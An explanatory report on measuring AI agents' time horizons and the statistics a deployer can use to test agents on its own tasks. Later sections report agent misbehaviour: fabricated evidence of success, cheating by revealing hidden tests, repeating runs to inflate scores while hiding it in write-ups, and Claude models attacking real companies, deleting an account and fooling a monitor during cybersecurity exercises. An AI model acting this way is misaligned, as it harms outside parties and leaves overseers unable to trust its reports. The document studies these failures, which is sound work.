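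Impossible tasks could explain more. People sometimes ask for a speed-up that the hardware doesn't allow, or for the cause of a fault that left no trace. Test designers try to remove such tasks, but a researcher's work still includes them. Even a small share has a large effect at 80% success, because it uses up most of the 20% failure rate that this standard allows. The table shows the effect on an agent with a 10-hour horizon and a slope of 0.8 when a fixed share of its tasks at every length is impossible.

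| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10 h | 1 h 46 min |
| 5% | 8 h 46 min | 1 h 14 min |
| 10% | 7 h 34 min | 45 min |
| 15% | 6 h 24 min | 19 min |
| 20% | 5 h 17 min | none |

If 15% of tasks are impossible, the 80% horizon is between five and six times shorter than if all were possible, even though the agent is equally capable. If 20% are impossible, no task is short enough for the agent to succeed 80% of the time. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, so at most 21% of those tasks can have been impossible. The share could be higher for other kinds of work.

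Another possible explanation is that METR and OpenAI count different people's hours. METR counts a newcomer's hours, while OpenAI's estimates may assume a researcher who already knows the code and would finish the same job much faster. METR found that its contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers. At that ratio, OpenAI's 12 minutes would be about one to three and a half hours on METR's scale.

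Benchmarks also differ in whether their human times assume help from AI. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which estimates horizons on a set of unusual machine-learning problems, uses a language model's estimates of how long a researcher would take without AI. METR let people use language models on its RE-Bench tasks. People finish sooner with AI help, so the tasks count as shorter and the model's measured horizon is shorter too.

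None of these explanations accounts for the 33-fold gap alone, but together they could. If 10% of tasks are impossible, the gap falls to about 14-fold. If OpenAI's hours also measure how long insiders would take, and outsiders would take five times as long, it falls below threefold. The 2.3-fold systematic error in METR's human times that ErnestScribbler considered would account for most of the rest. Nobody has measured the share of impossible tasks at OpenAI or asked outsiders to repeat its researchers' work, so this shows only that the two sets of figures could both be right.

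Naam's practical point holds either way. A company can't tell an agent to skip the impossible requests, because it doesn't know which they are, and its managers measure tasks by how long their own staff would take. For them, the length of task an agent can complete without help 80% of the time is closer to a quarter of an hour than to a working day. His claim that the charts are wrong is harder to defend. METR measures performance on well-specified, automatically scored tasks, and has published many of the reasons this differs from ordinary work.

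### Success that no program can score

A scoring program can usually check only whether the code works. A maintainer has to keep working with the code, so they also care whether it is readable, documented, tested and consistent with the rest of the project.

In its 2025 research update *Algorithmic vs. Holistic Evaluation*, METR compared automated test results with human code review. It gave 18 real tasks from open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which passed the projects' own tests 38% of the time. Reviewers examined a sample of its work and found nothing that a maintainer could have accepted as it stood.

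Later models do better, but the gap remains. SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, also scores solutions by running tests. *AI time horizons double every seven months METR study shows* (2026) reports that human maintainers rejected half of the agents' changes that had passed, because of poor code quality or broken conventions.

Rejections by maintainers affect the horizon in the same way as impossible tasks. If maintainers accept only half of the changes that pass the tests, an agent that passes every test still has a success rate of 50%, and it has no 80% horizon, however short the tasks are. This calculation is too harsh for normal work, because a human contributor whose first version is rejected gets comments and tries again. An agent could do the same, but somebody would have to write the comments, which OpenAI would count as an intervention.

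Using tasks that a program can score also affects how fast the horizons appear to grow. Companies train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

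### Unclear goals and missing context

Real tasks tend to be messier than test tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated METR's original tasks on 16 signs of messiness, including whether the agent can make irreversible mistakes, whether its environment changes while it works, and whether it has to find out for itself what matters. Models did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length. No task scored above 8, whereas the researchers thought that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. But models had improved at about the same rate on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks, so messiness seemed to lower the horizon without slowing its growth.

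METR's November 2026 update included tasks that depend much more on judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and that the METR researchers who scored the designs considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. Kinniment and colleagues chose these tasks for their relevance to automating AI research, where much of the work is deciding which experiment is worth running.

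A result like this can't go on the time-horizon chart. If an evaluation would take a person two weeks to design and every model fails, the task shows only that the models' horizon for such work is under two weeks. When a model designs a poor evaluation in ten minutes, the length of the task didn't cause the failure, and the model may have lacked knowledge of what makes an evaluation useful.

OpenAI's researchers similarly criticised the agents' research judgement and talked of "AI slop". When OpenAI asked about some of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But the limit may be moving. The researchers also said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training the next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and one of them had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas.

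### Six models try Epoch AI's own work

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) is the closest thing to a job trial. It tested six models on work that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. Epoch's researchers graded the results against a list of everything they would require of a colleague, so a score of 100% means that Epoch could hand over the task.

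In the October round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that this doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to doing the job. The missing items may be the hardest, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back every result if a person had submitted it.

Two of the failures show how this happens. GPT-6 Astra ran a small pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Fable 5.1 received many examples of Epoch's house style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. A program could have passed both pieces of work if it checked only that the experiment ran and that the chart contained the right numbers.

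The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended work. Before the October results, Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step.

Newer models still fell short in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) again tested six models, and none met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 82%. Two Claude models did reach the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and struggled to pick out the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, so asking a model to review its own draft would probably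 not have caught these problems.

Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have nearly the same ECI but scored 17 points apart on Epoch's work, which is further evidence against converting the index into a horizon for real tasks. The gap also gives some support to the idea that Anthropic's agents are ahead in use, though not by enough to meet the standard.

Epoch's trial covers only one small organisation's work, and its score, the percentage of a task's requirements met, doesn't directly measure task length. The people who designed the tasks also set the standard, and a strict employer will find fault with work that another would accept. But the trial does show that a model can meet most of a task's requirements and still leave a person to find and fix the rest.

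### The horizon depends on the kind of work

An average over all of a company's tasks hides large differences between them. From 1 August to 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving its models. If the two kinds of task were equally long, and METR's curve applied with a slope of 0.8, the horizon for monitoring would be about 20 times as long as the horizon for writing that code. But checking on a training run can be quick, so the monitoring tasks were probably shorter and the true ratio may be smaller.

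METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons from other organisations' benchmarks and found differences of this size between whole fields. It is the source of the 40- to 100-fold gap that Kwa reports for operating a computer through its screen. Horizons for computer use were nevertheless growing about as fast as those for software, but progress in self-driving was slower.

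If the horizon in computer use keeps growing at the same pace as in software, doubling every 131 days, a gap of that size means a delay of about two years. Two models from spring 2026 scored low on even the shortest tasks in *OSWorld 2.0*, which fits this delay reasonably well, since the 50% horizon in software reached an hour only in early 2025.

Those comparisons are between benchmarks, so each field's figure has the same weaknesses as METR's software horizon, and often relies on worse estimates of how long the tasks take people. The figures are still more useful to a deployer than the headline number. An accounts department that wants an agent to click through an old invoicing program should expect a horizon closer to the one for computer use, even if the same model can write a new invoicing program.

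## How can a deployer measure the horizon on its own tasks?

A company can test an agent on jobs its own staff have already finished. These jobs provide real requests, some record of how long each one took, and a human result to compare with the agent's. METR's procedure is a good model, but the company needs to know the agent's demonstrated horizon at the success rate the company itself requires, with an allowance for luck.

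### The procedure

1. Define the class of tasks. "Bug fixes in the billing system" is narrow enough for the results to carry over to next month's work, and "software" is not.
2. Draw past tasks at random from several length bands. Include jobs that staff abandoned, because the agent will get requests like those too. Treat near-copies as one task.
3. Have two people estimate how long each task would take a person, before the agent tries it. Anyone who has just watched an agent finish a job in three minutes will struggle to see it as a four-hour job.
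4. Write down what counts as success, including what the agent must not do along the way.
5. Run each task about three times in the scaffold the agent will use at work, with the same tools, permissions and limits. Start every run from a fresh copy of the files as they were before anyone did the job.
6. Mix the agent's results with those of the staff, and have people grade them without knowing which are which.
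7. Fit a curve of success against length, and read the horizon from its lower confidence bound.

The time estimates in step 3 can assume that the company's own experienced staff do the work, as long as the company measures later tasks the same way. The resulting horizon will look shorter than METR's, which is based on the time a newcomer takes.

Grading the staff's work also checks the graders' standard. If they reject 10% of it, either they are stricter than the company is in practice, or the company is holding the agent to a higher standard than its staff by requiring 95%.

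Step 4 needs a yes-or-no criterion, but partial credit helps explain failures. Khanal and colleagues split each of their tasks into three to six weighted parts. For a slow database query, finding the cause earned 25%, a working fix 35%, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests 20% each. An agent that scores 80% but doesn't keep the data intact has still failed the task.

A single run can't separate dependable successes from lucky ones. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a set of operations-research problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro tried 107 tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 every time.

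### How many tasks?

Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of a class of tasks. It would complete 14 randomly chosen ones without a failure only 4.4% of the time. If a company sees 14 successes in a row, it can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is above 80%. For a required rate p and confidence C, the number of tasks is

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(p)

This rule is standard in manufacturing, and Quality Digest calls it the success run theorem. By the same relation, n straight successes support a success rate of α^(1/n), where α = 1 − C (Turpin, Patin and colleagues, 2023, *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*). At 95% confidence, ten straight successes support a rate of only 74%. For larger samples at the same confidence, 1 − 3/n is a good approximation.

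The binomial distribution also gives the sample sizes for a test that tolerates a failure or two.

| Success rate to support at 95% confidence | Tasks needed, no failures | One failure | Two failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The company has to choose a column, and so the number of failures it will allow, before it starts. Accendo Reliability, an engineering website, warns that the zero-failure formula no longer applies once anything fails, and that lowering the confidence level afterwards is bad practice. Adding tasks afterwards is a similar mistake, though less obvious. If a company plans 29 tasks but is willing to add 17 more after one failure, to reach the 46 in the next column, an agent whose true success rate is exactly 90% has a 7.2% chance of passing, up from 4.7% in the original test.

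Zero-failure tests need the fewest tasks, but they reject many good agents. An agent that succeeds 97% of the time has only a 41% chance of completing 29 tasks without a failure. It has a 72% chance of passing the 61-task test, which allows two failures. Both tests set the same standard, but an agent that meets it is more likely to pass the larger one.

For most long work, measuring at 99% requires more tasks than a deployer can realistically collect. If each task takes four hours, the 299 tasks needed represent almost 1,200 hours of past work, which somebody has to find, restore and grade.

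### Why repeated runs are not new tasks

An agent that fixes the same bug 59 times has shown that it can fix that bug, but it may still fail on a different one. The 59 runs give the company only one task's worth of evidence about its other bugs.

In *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that rerunning the same problems adds little precision. They gave 16 models 99 recent programming problems, with five runs per problem under each of two prompts. About 80% of the time, a model passed all five runs at a problem or failed all five. Treating every run as independent made the confidence interval for new problems about half as wide as it should have been. Even unlimited repetition would have narrowed the correct interval by only 14% for the median model.

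The size of the effect depends on ρ, the correlation between runs of the same task. If a company runs n tasks k times each, the runs are worth about

nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent results. When ρ is 0, every run counts in full. When ρ is 1, the repeats add nothing and the total is n. Zhou and colleagues found a median ρ of 0.74, at which their 495 runs per model and prompt were worth about 124 independent results. They tested only single answers to coding problems, but *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests agents on simulated office work, found a correlation of 0.48 in its pilot. The remedy in both cases is to treat the whole task as the unit when calculating the interval. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) does the same with 15 tasks, and presents its intervals as descriptions of those tasks only.

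Repeated runs are still useful for comparing two scaffolds on the same tasks. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. More runs give a more precise estimate of the first, which is enough for that comparison. To estimate how well a model will do on next month's work, a deployer needs the second, and therefore more tasks.

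### A worked example with invented data

A company requires a 90% success rate. It draws ten past tasks from each of four length bands and runs each task three times. The results in the table are invented.

| Human completion time | Successful runs | Success rate | Lower bound, wrongly counting 30 runs | Lower bound, counting 10 tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 to 15 minutes | 30 of 30 | 100% | 90% | 74% |
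| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 27 of 30 | 90% | 76% | 61% |
| 1 to 4 hours | 24 of 30 | 80% | 64% | 49% |
| 4 to 16 hours | 15 of 30 | 50% | 34% | 22% |

The bounds are exact binomial bounds at 95% confidence. *Confidence intervals*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute, recommends this method for small samples. The last column counts each task once, so 27 successes in 30 runs become 9 in 10 tasks.

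The agent's success rates meet the requirement for tasks of up to an hour, but the correct lower bounds don't meet it in any band, because even a perfect record on ten tasks gives a lower bound of only 74%. A deployer using the mistaken column would have approved tasks of up to 15 minutes.

Counting each task once is slightly too strict, since repeats add some information. If the correlation between repeats of a task is 0.48 to 0.74, the 30 runs carry as much information as 12 to 15 independent tasks. A perfect record would then support a success rate of 78% to 82%, which is still below 90%.

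A fitted curve uses all forty tasks. With each task placed at the middle of its band on a logarithmic scale, METR's formula gives a 50% horizon of about eight hours and a 90% horizon of about 48 minutes. The curve's lower bound is 90% at a task length of between two and seven minutes, depending on the approximation used. The curve makes fuller use of the data than the separate bands do, but only by assuming that success falls with length as the formula describes. A company that calculates its bound by resampling tasks should also check the shortest band by hand, because resampling ten tasks that all succeeded gives 100% every time, which hides the uncertainty.

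The company could add 19 tasks to the shortest band. If the agent completes those too, its 29 successes support a success rate of at least 90%, and its demonstrated horizon is 15 minutes. More tasks may not help in the next band, because if the agent's true success rate there is exactly 90%, the lower bound will usually stay below 90% however many tasks the company adds.

Merging the two shortest bands gives a combined success rate of 95%, but with 19 successes in 20 tasks, the lower confidence bound is only 78%. The 95% average would also hold only while half the work stayed under 15 minutes.

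### What can bias the result

Confidence bounds account for chance in which tasks were sampled, but not for a sample that differs from the work the agent will get. The most likely cause of such a difference is sampling from records of what staff already delegate to agents. People may hand over nearly all their ten-minute tasks but only the clearest of their four-hour ones, which would make the agent look better at long tasks than it is. OpenAI's internal figures could have this problem. A deployer can avoid it by sampling from all its past work, including tasks nobody would have thought to give an agent.

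Past work may also have been in the model's training data, particularly if the company publishes its code. Private tasks, or ones finished after the model's training data ends, are safer. A new NIST programme that keeps its test data from developers could also help. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, organisations can contribute their own datasets and see how leading models perform on them.

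Faults in the test equipment can look like failures of the agent. In *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), 14 of 47 submissions in one set of programs initially scored zero because the researchers' software had dated every file 1 January 1970, and a common packaging tool rejects files dated before 1980. A deployer should rerun such cases. But if a provider's content filter or a timeout stopped the run and would also stop the agent in real use, the run should count as a failure. The deployer should set this rule before the test and check successes for faults too, because reviewing only the failed runs can only raise the success rate.

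Graders who see only the final output can miss serious mistakes. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives the example of τ-bench, a customer-service simulation where the full logs showed that wrong charges and refunds were every model's most common violation. The final accuracy scores didn't reveal this. Logs would spoil the blind grading in step 6 because they show that an agent did the work, so a second person can check them for forbidden actions and made-up evidence after the grades are in.

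The company has to test again whenever it adopts a new model or scaffold, because the old figure will be out of date. Rerunning the same tasks is an easy first check, as long as the company allows for chance. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)*, an unchanged coding agent succeeded in 103 of 512 runs in one session and 97 in another. On a set like that, a new version would have to gain or lose about three percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The company also needs some fresh tasks each time, because staff will have adjusted their instructions to suit the old ones.

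### Required length or run length?

The horizon should be measured by how long a task would take a person, not by how long the agent runs. The deployer has to decide whether to delegate a task before the run starts, when nobody knows how long the run will be.

Run length also depends partly on whether the agent succeeds, since repeated failures make a run longer. If a company plotted success against the number of operations, a bungled short task would count as a failure on a long one, and the agent would seem better at short tasks than it is. An agent that gives up early would seem worse at short tasks than it is, because its failures would be counted among the short runs.

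Recording run length separately is still useful for setting budgets and knowing how long the agent works between checks. The record should include changes to outside systems, which Wang and colleagues count as part of a run's length. These changes matter most when assessing damage, but are easy to leave out of a log.

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko tested whether agents can control and predict how long they run. They took 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks and added an instruction to work for the whole of a stated period, from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent attempted each task with three different periods, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. In separate runs without a time request, they compared the agent's forecast of how long it would take with how long it took.

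| Agent | Runs within 5% of the requested time | Typical miss | Run length when asked for 16 times as long | Typical miss when forecasting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra in Codex | 63% | 1.2-fold | 12.1 times as long | 2.9-fold |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 39% | 1.8-fold | 5.0 times as long | 3.8-fold |
| Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code | 4% | 2.9-fold | 1.9 times as long | 2.6-fold |

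Fable mostly took as long as the task needed, regardless of the request, except on open-ended work such as optimising a program. Swapping the scaffolds on a smaller set of tasks changed this only slightly, so the difference comes mainly from the models.

Astra kept close to the time it was asked to work, but didn't always use all of it. The researchers could classify 158 of its runs. It slept in 14 of them after apparently finishing, and went back over earlier work in 74. Each agent scored the same with the longest requested time as with the shortest on nearly two thirds of the tasks, and higher on about a quarter. An agent that runs for four hours on request may therefore have done 15 minutes of work and spent the rest of the time waiting.

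The forecasts were usually too high. All three agents had a median forecast of 15 minutes, while their median runs took between 6 and 13 minutes. In an earlier experiment with Fable 5 and Sol, the forecasts were three to four times longer when the agents were asked how long a skilled human would take instead of how long they would take themselves. A company that uses a model to estimate task lengths should therefore specify whose time it means and check a sample of the estimates against its own records.

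Agents were much better at judging how long a finished run had taken, largely because the log contained timestamps. Without time cues, Sol's typical error grew from 7% to a factor of more than five. It is safer to time runs from outside the agent's environment, as the researchers did. Each agent ran each task only once per requested period, so the averages are more reliable than any single task's result.

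### Measures beyond the success rate

Two agents with the same horizon can differ in how they fail. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* proposes twelve measures of reliability in four groups and applies them to 15 models on τ-bench and on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks.

| Group | What it covers | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Whether results, actions and costs repeat | Run each task five times |
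| Robustness | Whether small changes cause failure | Reword requests, rename data fields, make some tool calls fail |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | Ask for its confidence after each task |
| Safety | How often it breaks rules, and how badly | Check the logs against a list of rules |

A company can calculate how consistent an agent's outcomes are from runs it already has. If the agent succeeds in a share q of its runs at a task, the task scores (2q − 1)², and the company averages these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Because an agent that fails every run also gets a perfect score, the average is of little use without the success rate.

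Rewording the requests may be the most valuable addition to the procedure. Most of the models coped well with failing tools and renamed fields, but many did worse when a request was reworded. A company's staff will phrase the same job in many ways, but each of its test tasks has only one wording.

The overall average excludes the safety score, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a disaster in the remaining 1% would still have a high average. The other scores improved only slightly over two years of model releases, even as accuracy rose. This finding comes from two benchmarks with one scaffold each, so a deployer can't assume that its own agent has the same weaknesses.

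## What goes wrong when a task exceeds the model's horizon?

When a task exceeds an agent's horizon, most of the damage comes from failures that nobody notices, or that somebody notices only after other work depends on them. If the agent fails early and reports the failure, the deployer loses only some computing time and gives the job to a person.

### How a failed task becomes a costly one

The log studies found that decisive errors tend to happen early and become visible only later. Such an error can waste at most an hour of work in a one-hour job, but it can waste all forty hours of a forty-hour job. It can also spread beyond the job. Wang and colleagues describe how a false statement that an agent retrieves can stay in its memory, pass to another agent, and eventually cause a change in an outside system.

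The agent's final report can then hide the mistake. A manager can check the work itself after a short task, but after a long one the report may be all that anybody reads. Agents made up evidence of success in about a quarter of the failed Terminal-Bench runs. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of open scientific problems, warns that a paper can seem sound even when the agent did not run the experiments as described.

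An agent may also pass a check without doing the job. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had run in the same scaffold. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs. Shortcuts are likely to matter more as tasks get harder, because an agent that can't complete a task as intended may still find a way to pass.

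Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports the same kind of excuse in the training of Claude Mythos 5. In 42% of the training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning, the model argued that breaking a rule didn't matter because the tests wouldn't check for it, making this the most common form of such reasoning.

Some actions also cannot be undone. Anthropic documents one from a cybersecurity exercise in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to break into a fictional company's application. A misconfiguration had left the exercise connected to the internet. After about 1,800 unsuccessful actions against the intended target, the model found a real company with almost the same name and attacked it instead. The model downloaded users' data and, about 100 actions after finding the company, deleted a user's account.

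According to Wang and colleagues, an agent restored to an earlier state can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software avoids this by attaching a key to each request, so that the receiving system recognises a duplicate. But an agent writes its request afresh each time, and the new version may not match the old key.

Finally, agents can produce more work than people can review. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of test runs for cases where a model had reached the internet. The search missed some, including a January incident that Anthropic discovered only in August. Anthropic then screened about 481 million records and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. Automated review can also miss problems. One monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions during its incident, because the monitor accepted the model's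 written claims that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning from the record, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### When detection matters more than the success rate

Suppose that a successful task saves 8 hours of staff time, a failure that reviewers catch costs 1 hour, and a failure they miss costs 40. If the agent succeeds with probability p, and reviewers catch a share d of its failures, the average gain per task in hours is

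8p − (1 − p) × (d + 40(1 − d))

At a 50% success rate, successes save an average of 4 hours per delegated task. If reviewers catch 90% of failures, failures waste an average of 2.45 hours per task, so delegation saves 1.55 hours overall. If reviewers catch only 70%, failures waste 6.35 hours and delegation loses 2.35. Delegation breaks even when reviewers catch about 82% of failures.

| Success rate | 70% of failures caught | 80% caught | 90% caught | All caught |
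| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | −4.42 h | −2.08 h | +0.26 h | +2.60 h |
| 50% | −2.35 h | −0.40 h | +1.55 h | +3.50 h |
| 60% | −0.28 h | +1.28 h | +2.84 h | +4.40 h |
| 90% | +5.93 h | +6.32 h | +6.71 h | +7.10 h |

A deployer might do better with a weaker agent whose mistakes are easy to spot. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time is worth using if reviewers catch 90% of its failures, but one that succeeds 60% of the time is not worth using if they catch only 70%.

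Catching failures matters most for tasks near or beyond the model's horizon, where they are common. Raising the share of failures caught from 70% to 90% adds almost four hours per task when the success rate is 50%, but only about three quarters of an hour when it is 90%. However, long tasks also tend to be the hardest to review.

The calculation leaves out review time. If reviewers need more than about an hour and a half per task to reach a 90% catch rate, the gain of 1.55 hours disappears. Reviewers will also reject some good work. If they reject a fifth of the successes, and each mistaken rejection wastes an hour, the gain falls to 0.65 hours.

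### Epoch AI's models overstated their results

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes a test of whether models could make a machine learning discovery on their own. Owen and Bye chose a recent paper that introduced Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither Claude Fable 5 nor GPT-5.6 Sol had seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours, no internet access, and the task of inventing a training method that beat a strong existing one.

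Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement on a generous reading, but it slowed training considerably. When Owen and Bye compared methods at similar training times and counted only the legitimate part of the gain, the figure was 15%, and Sol seemed to have achieved that by copying older methods. Fable's method brought no improvement.

Both models implied in their write-ups that they had succeeded. When their ideas stopped working, the models repeated almost identical training runs, which produced some better scores by chance. If the scores of identical runs have a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average, even if the method is useless. The logs show that both models recognised this. Fable described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, for some of the measures, and Sol's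 didn't mention them.

The write-ups also described the new methods at length without making clear that they had little effect or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye don't consider these statements directly untrue, and they can't tell whether the models were cheating, confused or incoherent. Whichever it was, a person has to check all the work before a research manager can rely on any of it.

The models had trouble carrying out a known idea as well as finding a new one. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the technique, but didn't mention SDPO in its write-up. Claude Fable 5.1 began to rebuild it but gave up after several failed experiments.

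### Two research papers that experts rejected

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar test with human judges. The team took the main research questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's data has changed. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of credit for running models, further credit for graphics processors, and web access to produce a paper on each question. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed Claude's as they would a conference submission.

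The persona paper scored 2 out of 6 and the data paper 1, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and the repair of crashed machines, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed in advance had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents lacked research judgement. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors', but they dropped the most ambitious ones within ten hours, after small tests on hand-picked or artificial data. The persona agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five.

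The data agent concluded from a few failed attempts that no detector of the kind it was looking for could exist, and wrote its paper about that. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". The paper is also an example of later work resting on an early mistake, because the agent rejected all six of its approaches within 14 hours and never revisited that decision in the 110 hours left before the original deadline.

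An AI reviewer read the agents' drafts repeatedly, never recommended acceptance, and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. Because the reviewer rejected every draft, Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether it could tell good papers from bad ones.

More time would probably not have helped much. Both agents spent less than half of their credit for running models, and one declared its work complete seven hours before the deadline. Other failures look like effects of a long run. The agents acknowledged rules about exploration time early in the run and later ignored them, and both papers exceeded the page limit, which would have led to rejection without review.

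These results rest on only two papers, and the reviewers knew an AI had written both. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is near. They repeated the data task with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex to check whether the scaffold was at fault. Sol used better data but spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Most of the money went to trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly or writing it up.

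Unlike Epoch AI's models, these agents reported their failures fairly honestly. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. Helper agents misrepresented or invented results five times, and the main agent, which had been told to double-check, caught it each time. Sol inflated its results when Epoch AI gave it a score to beat, but reported a negative result when Kirgis and colleagues gave it a question to answer. This compares only two runs, but it suggests that false reports depend on how people set the task as well as on how hard it is.

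Understanding why the runs failed took over a hundred hours of log analysis, according to *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a summary by two members of the team. A company that delegated many such projects could not spend that long on each one. The final papers were little help, and one reviewer found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important".

### Were the tasks in Anthropic's incidents too long?

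The deletion by Opus 4.7 happened in one of four incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. They involved four models and seven runs, each with about 10 to 34 hours of active work. The instructions wrongly stated that the models had no internet access. Anthropic first explained in July that the models had treated real systems as part of the exercise. By September, it had concluded that they had also discounted evidence in ways that let them continue, and had acted recklessly.

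In the runs that Anthropic examined in most depth, the models chose their harmful course at very different points, which suggests that a long series of failed attempts doesn't explain this behaviour.

| Model | Action at which it chose the harmful course | Last action in the run | What had happened by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 67 | 1,881 | It had just reached the internet |
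| Internal research model | 764 | 1,329 | Its target had shut down |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1,816 | 2,074 | It had failed to solve the exercise |

Mythos 5 had completed less than 4% of its run when it decided to publish a malicious software package, so fatigue or lost context can't explain the decision. It could recognise the evidence that it was on the real internet. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to be probably from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly treated only 1% that way. For the internal research model, the figures were 66% and 31% during the period when it was considering the question.

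Anthropic replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 made its decision, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model noted that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the rate of harmful action stayed at about 45%. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet made the model abandon its original route.

Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised the company as real but wrongly assumed that the organisers had included it in the exercise. When Anthropic added a notice that access was not permitted, the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's system fell from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was read-only. An explicit prohibition stopped all interaction.

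Length did contribute. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, the model stopped 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time if three more turns followed. Anthropic calls this a "momentum effect" and found the same pattern in the other two runs. Mythos 5 also became less likely to acknowledge that its actions might affect the real world. It did so in up to 88% of answers soon after its decision, but in only about 15% by action 250.

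But three turns is a very small part of a run of 1,881 actions. If a reminder loses much of its effect that quickly, it could also do so in a task of a few minutes.

The models' inability to finish or quit seems to have mattered more than how many hours they ran. The internal research model worked as intended until its target, which ran for only 24 hours, shut down automatically. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the exercise. A fault in the test software stopped it, and it tried seven more times. When Anthropic replayed the internal model's run with a working way to quit and no penalty for using it, the model always quit within four turns of finding its target gone.

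In a simulated version of the exercises, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% and 33% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the test was designed to provoke bad behaviour, but task length can't explain the difference between models. Anthropic attributes part of the difference to training. A version of Mythos 5 that was trained more on tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible, showed less biased reasoning.

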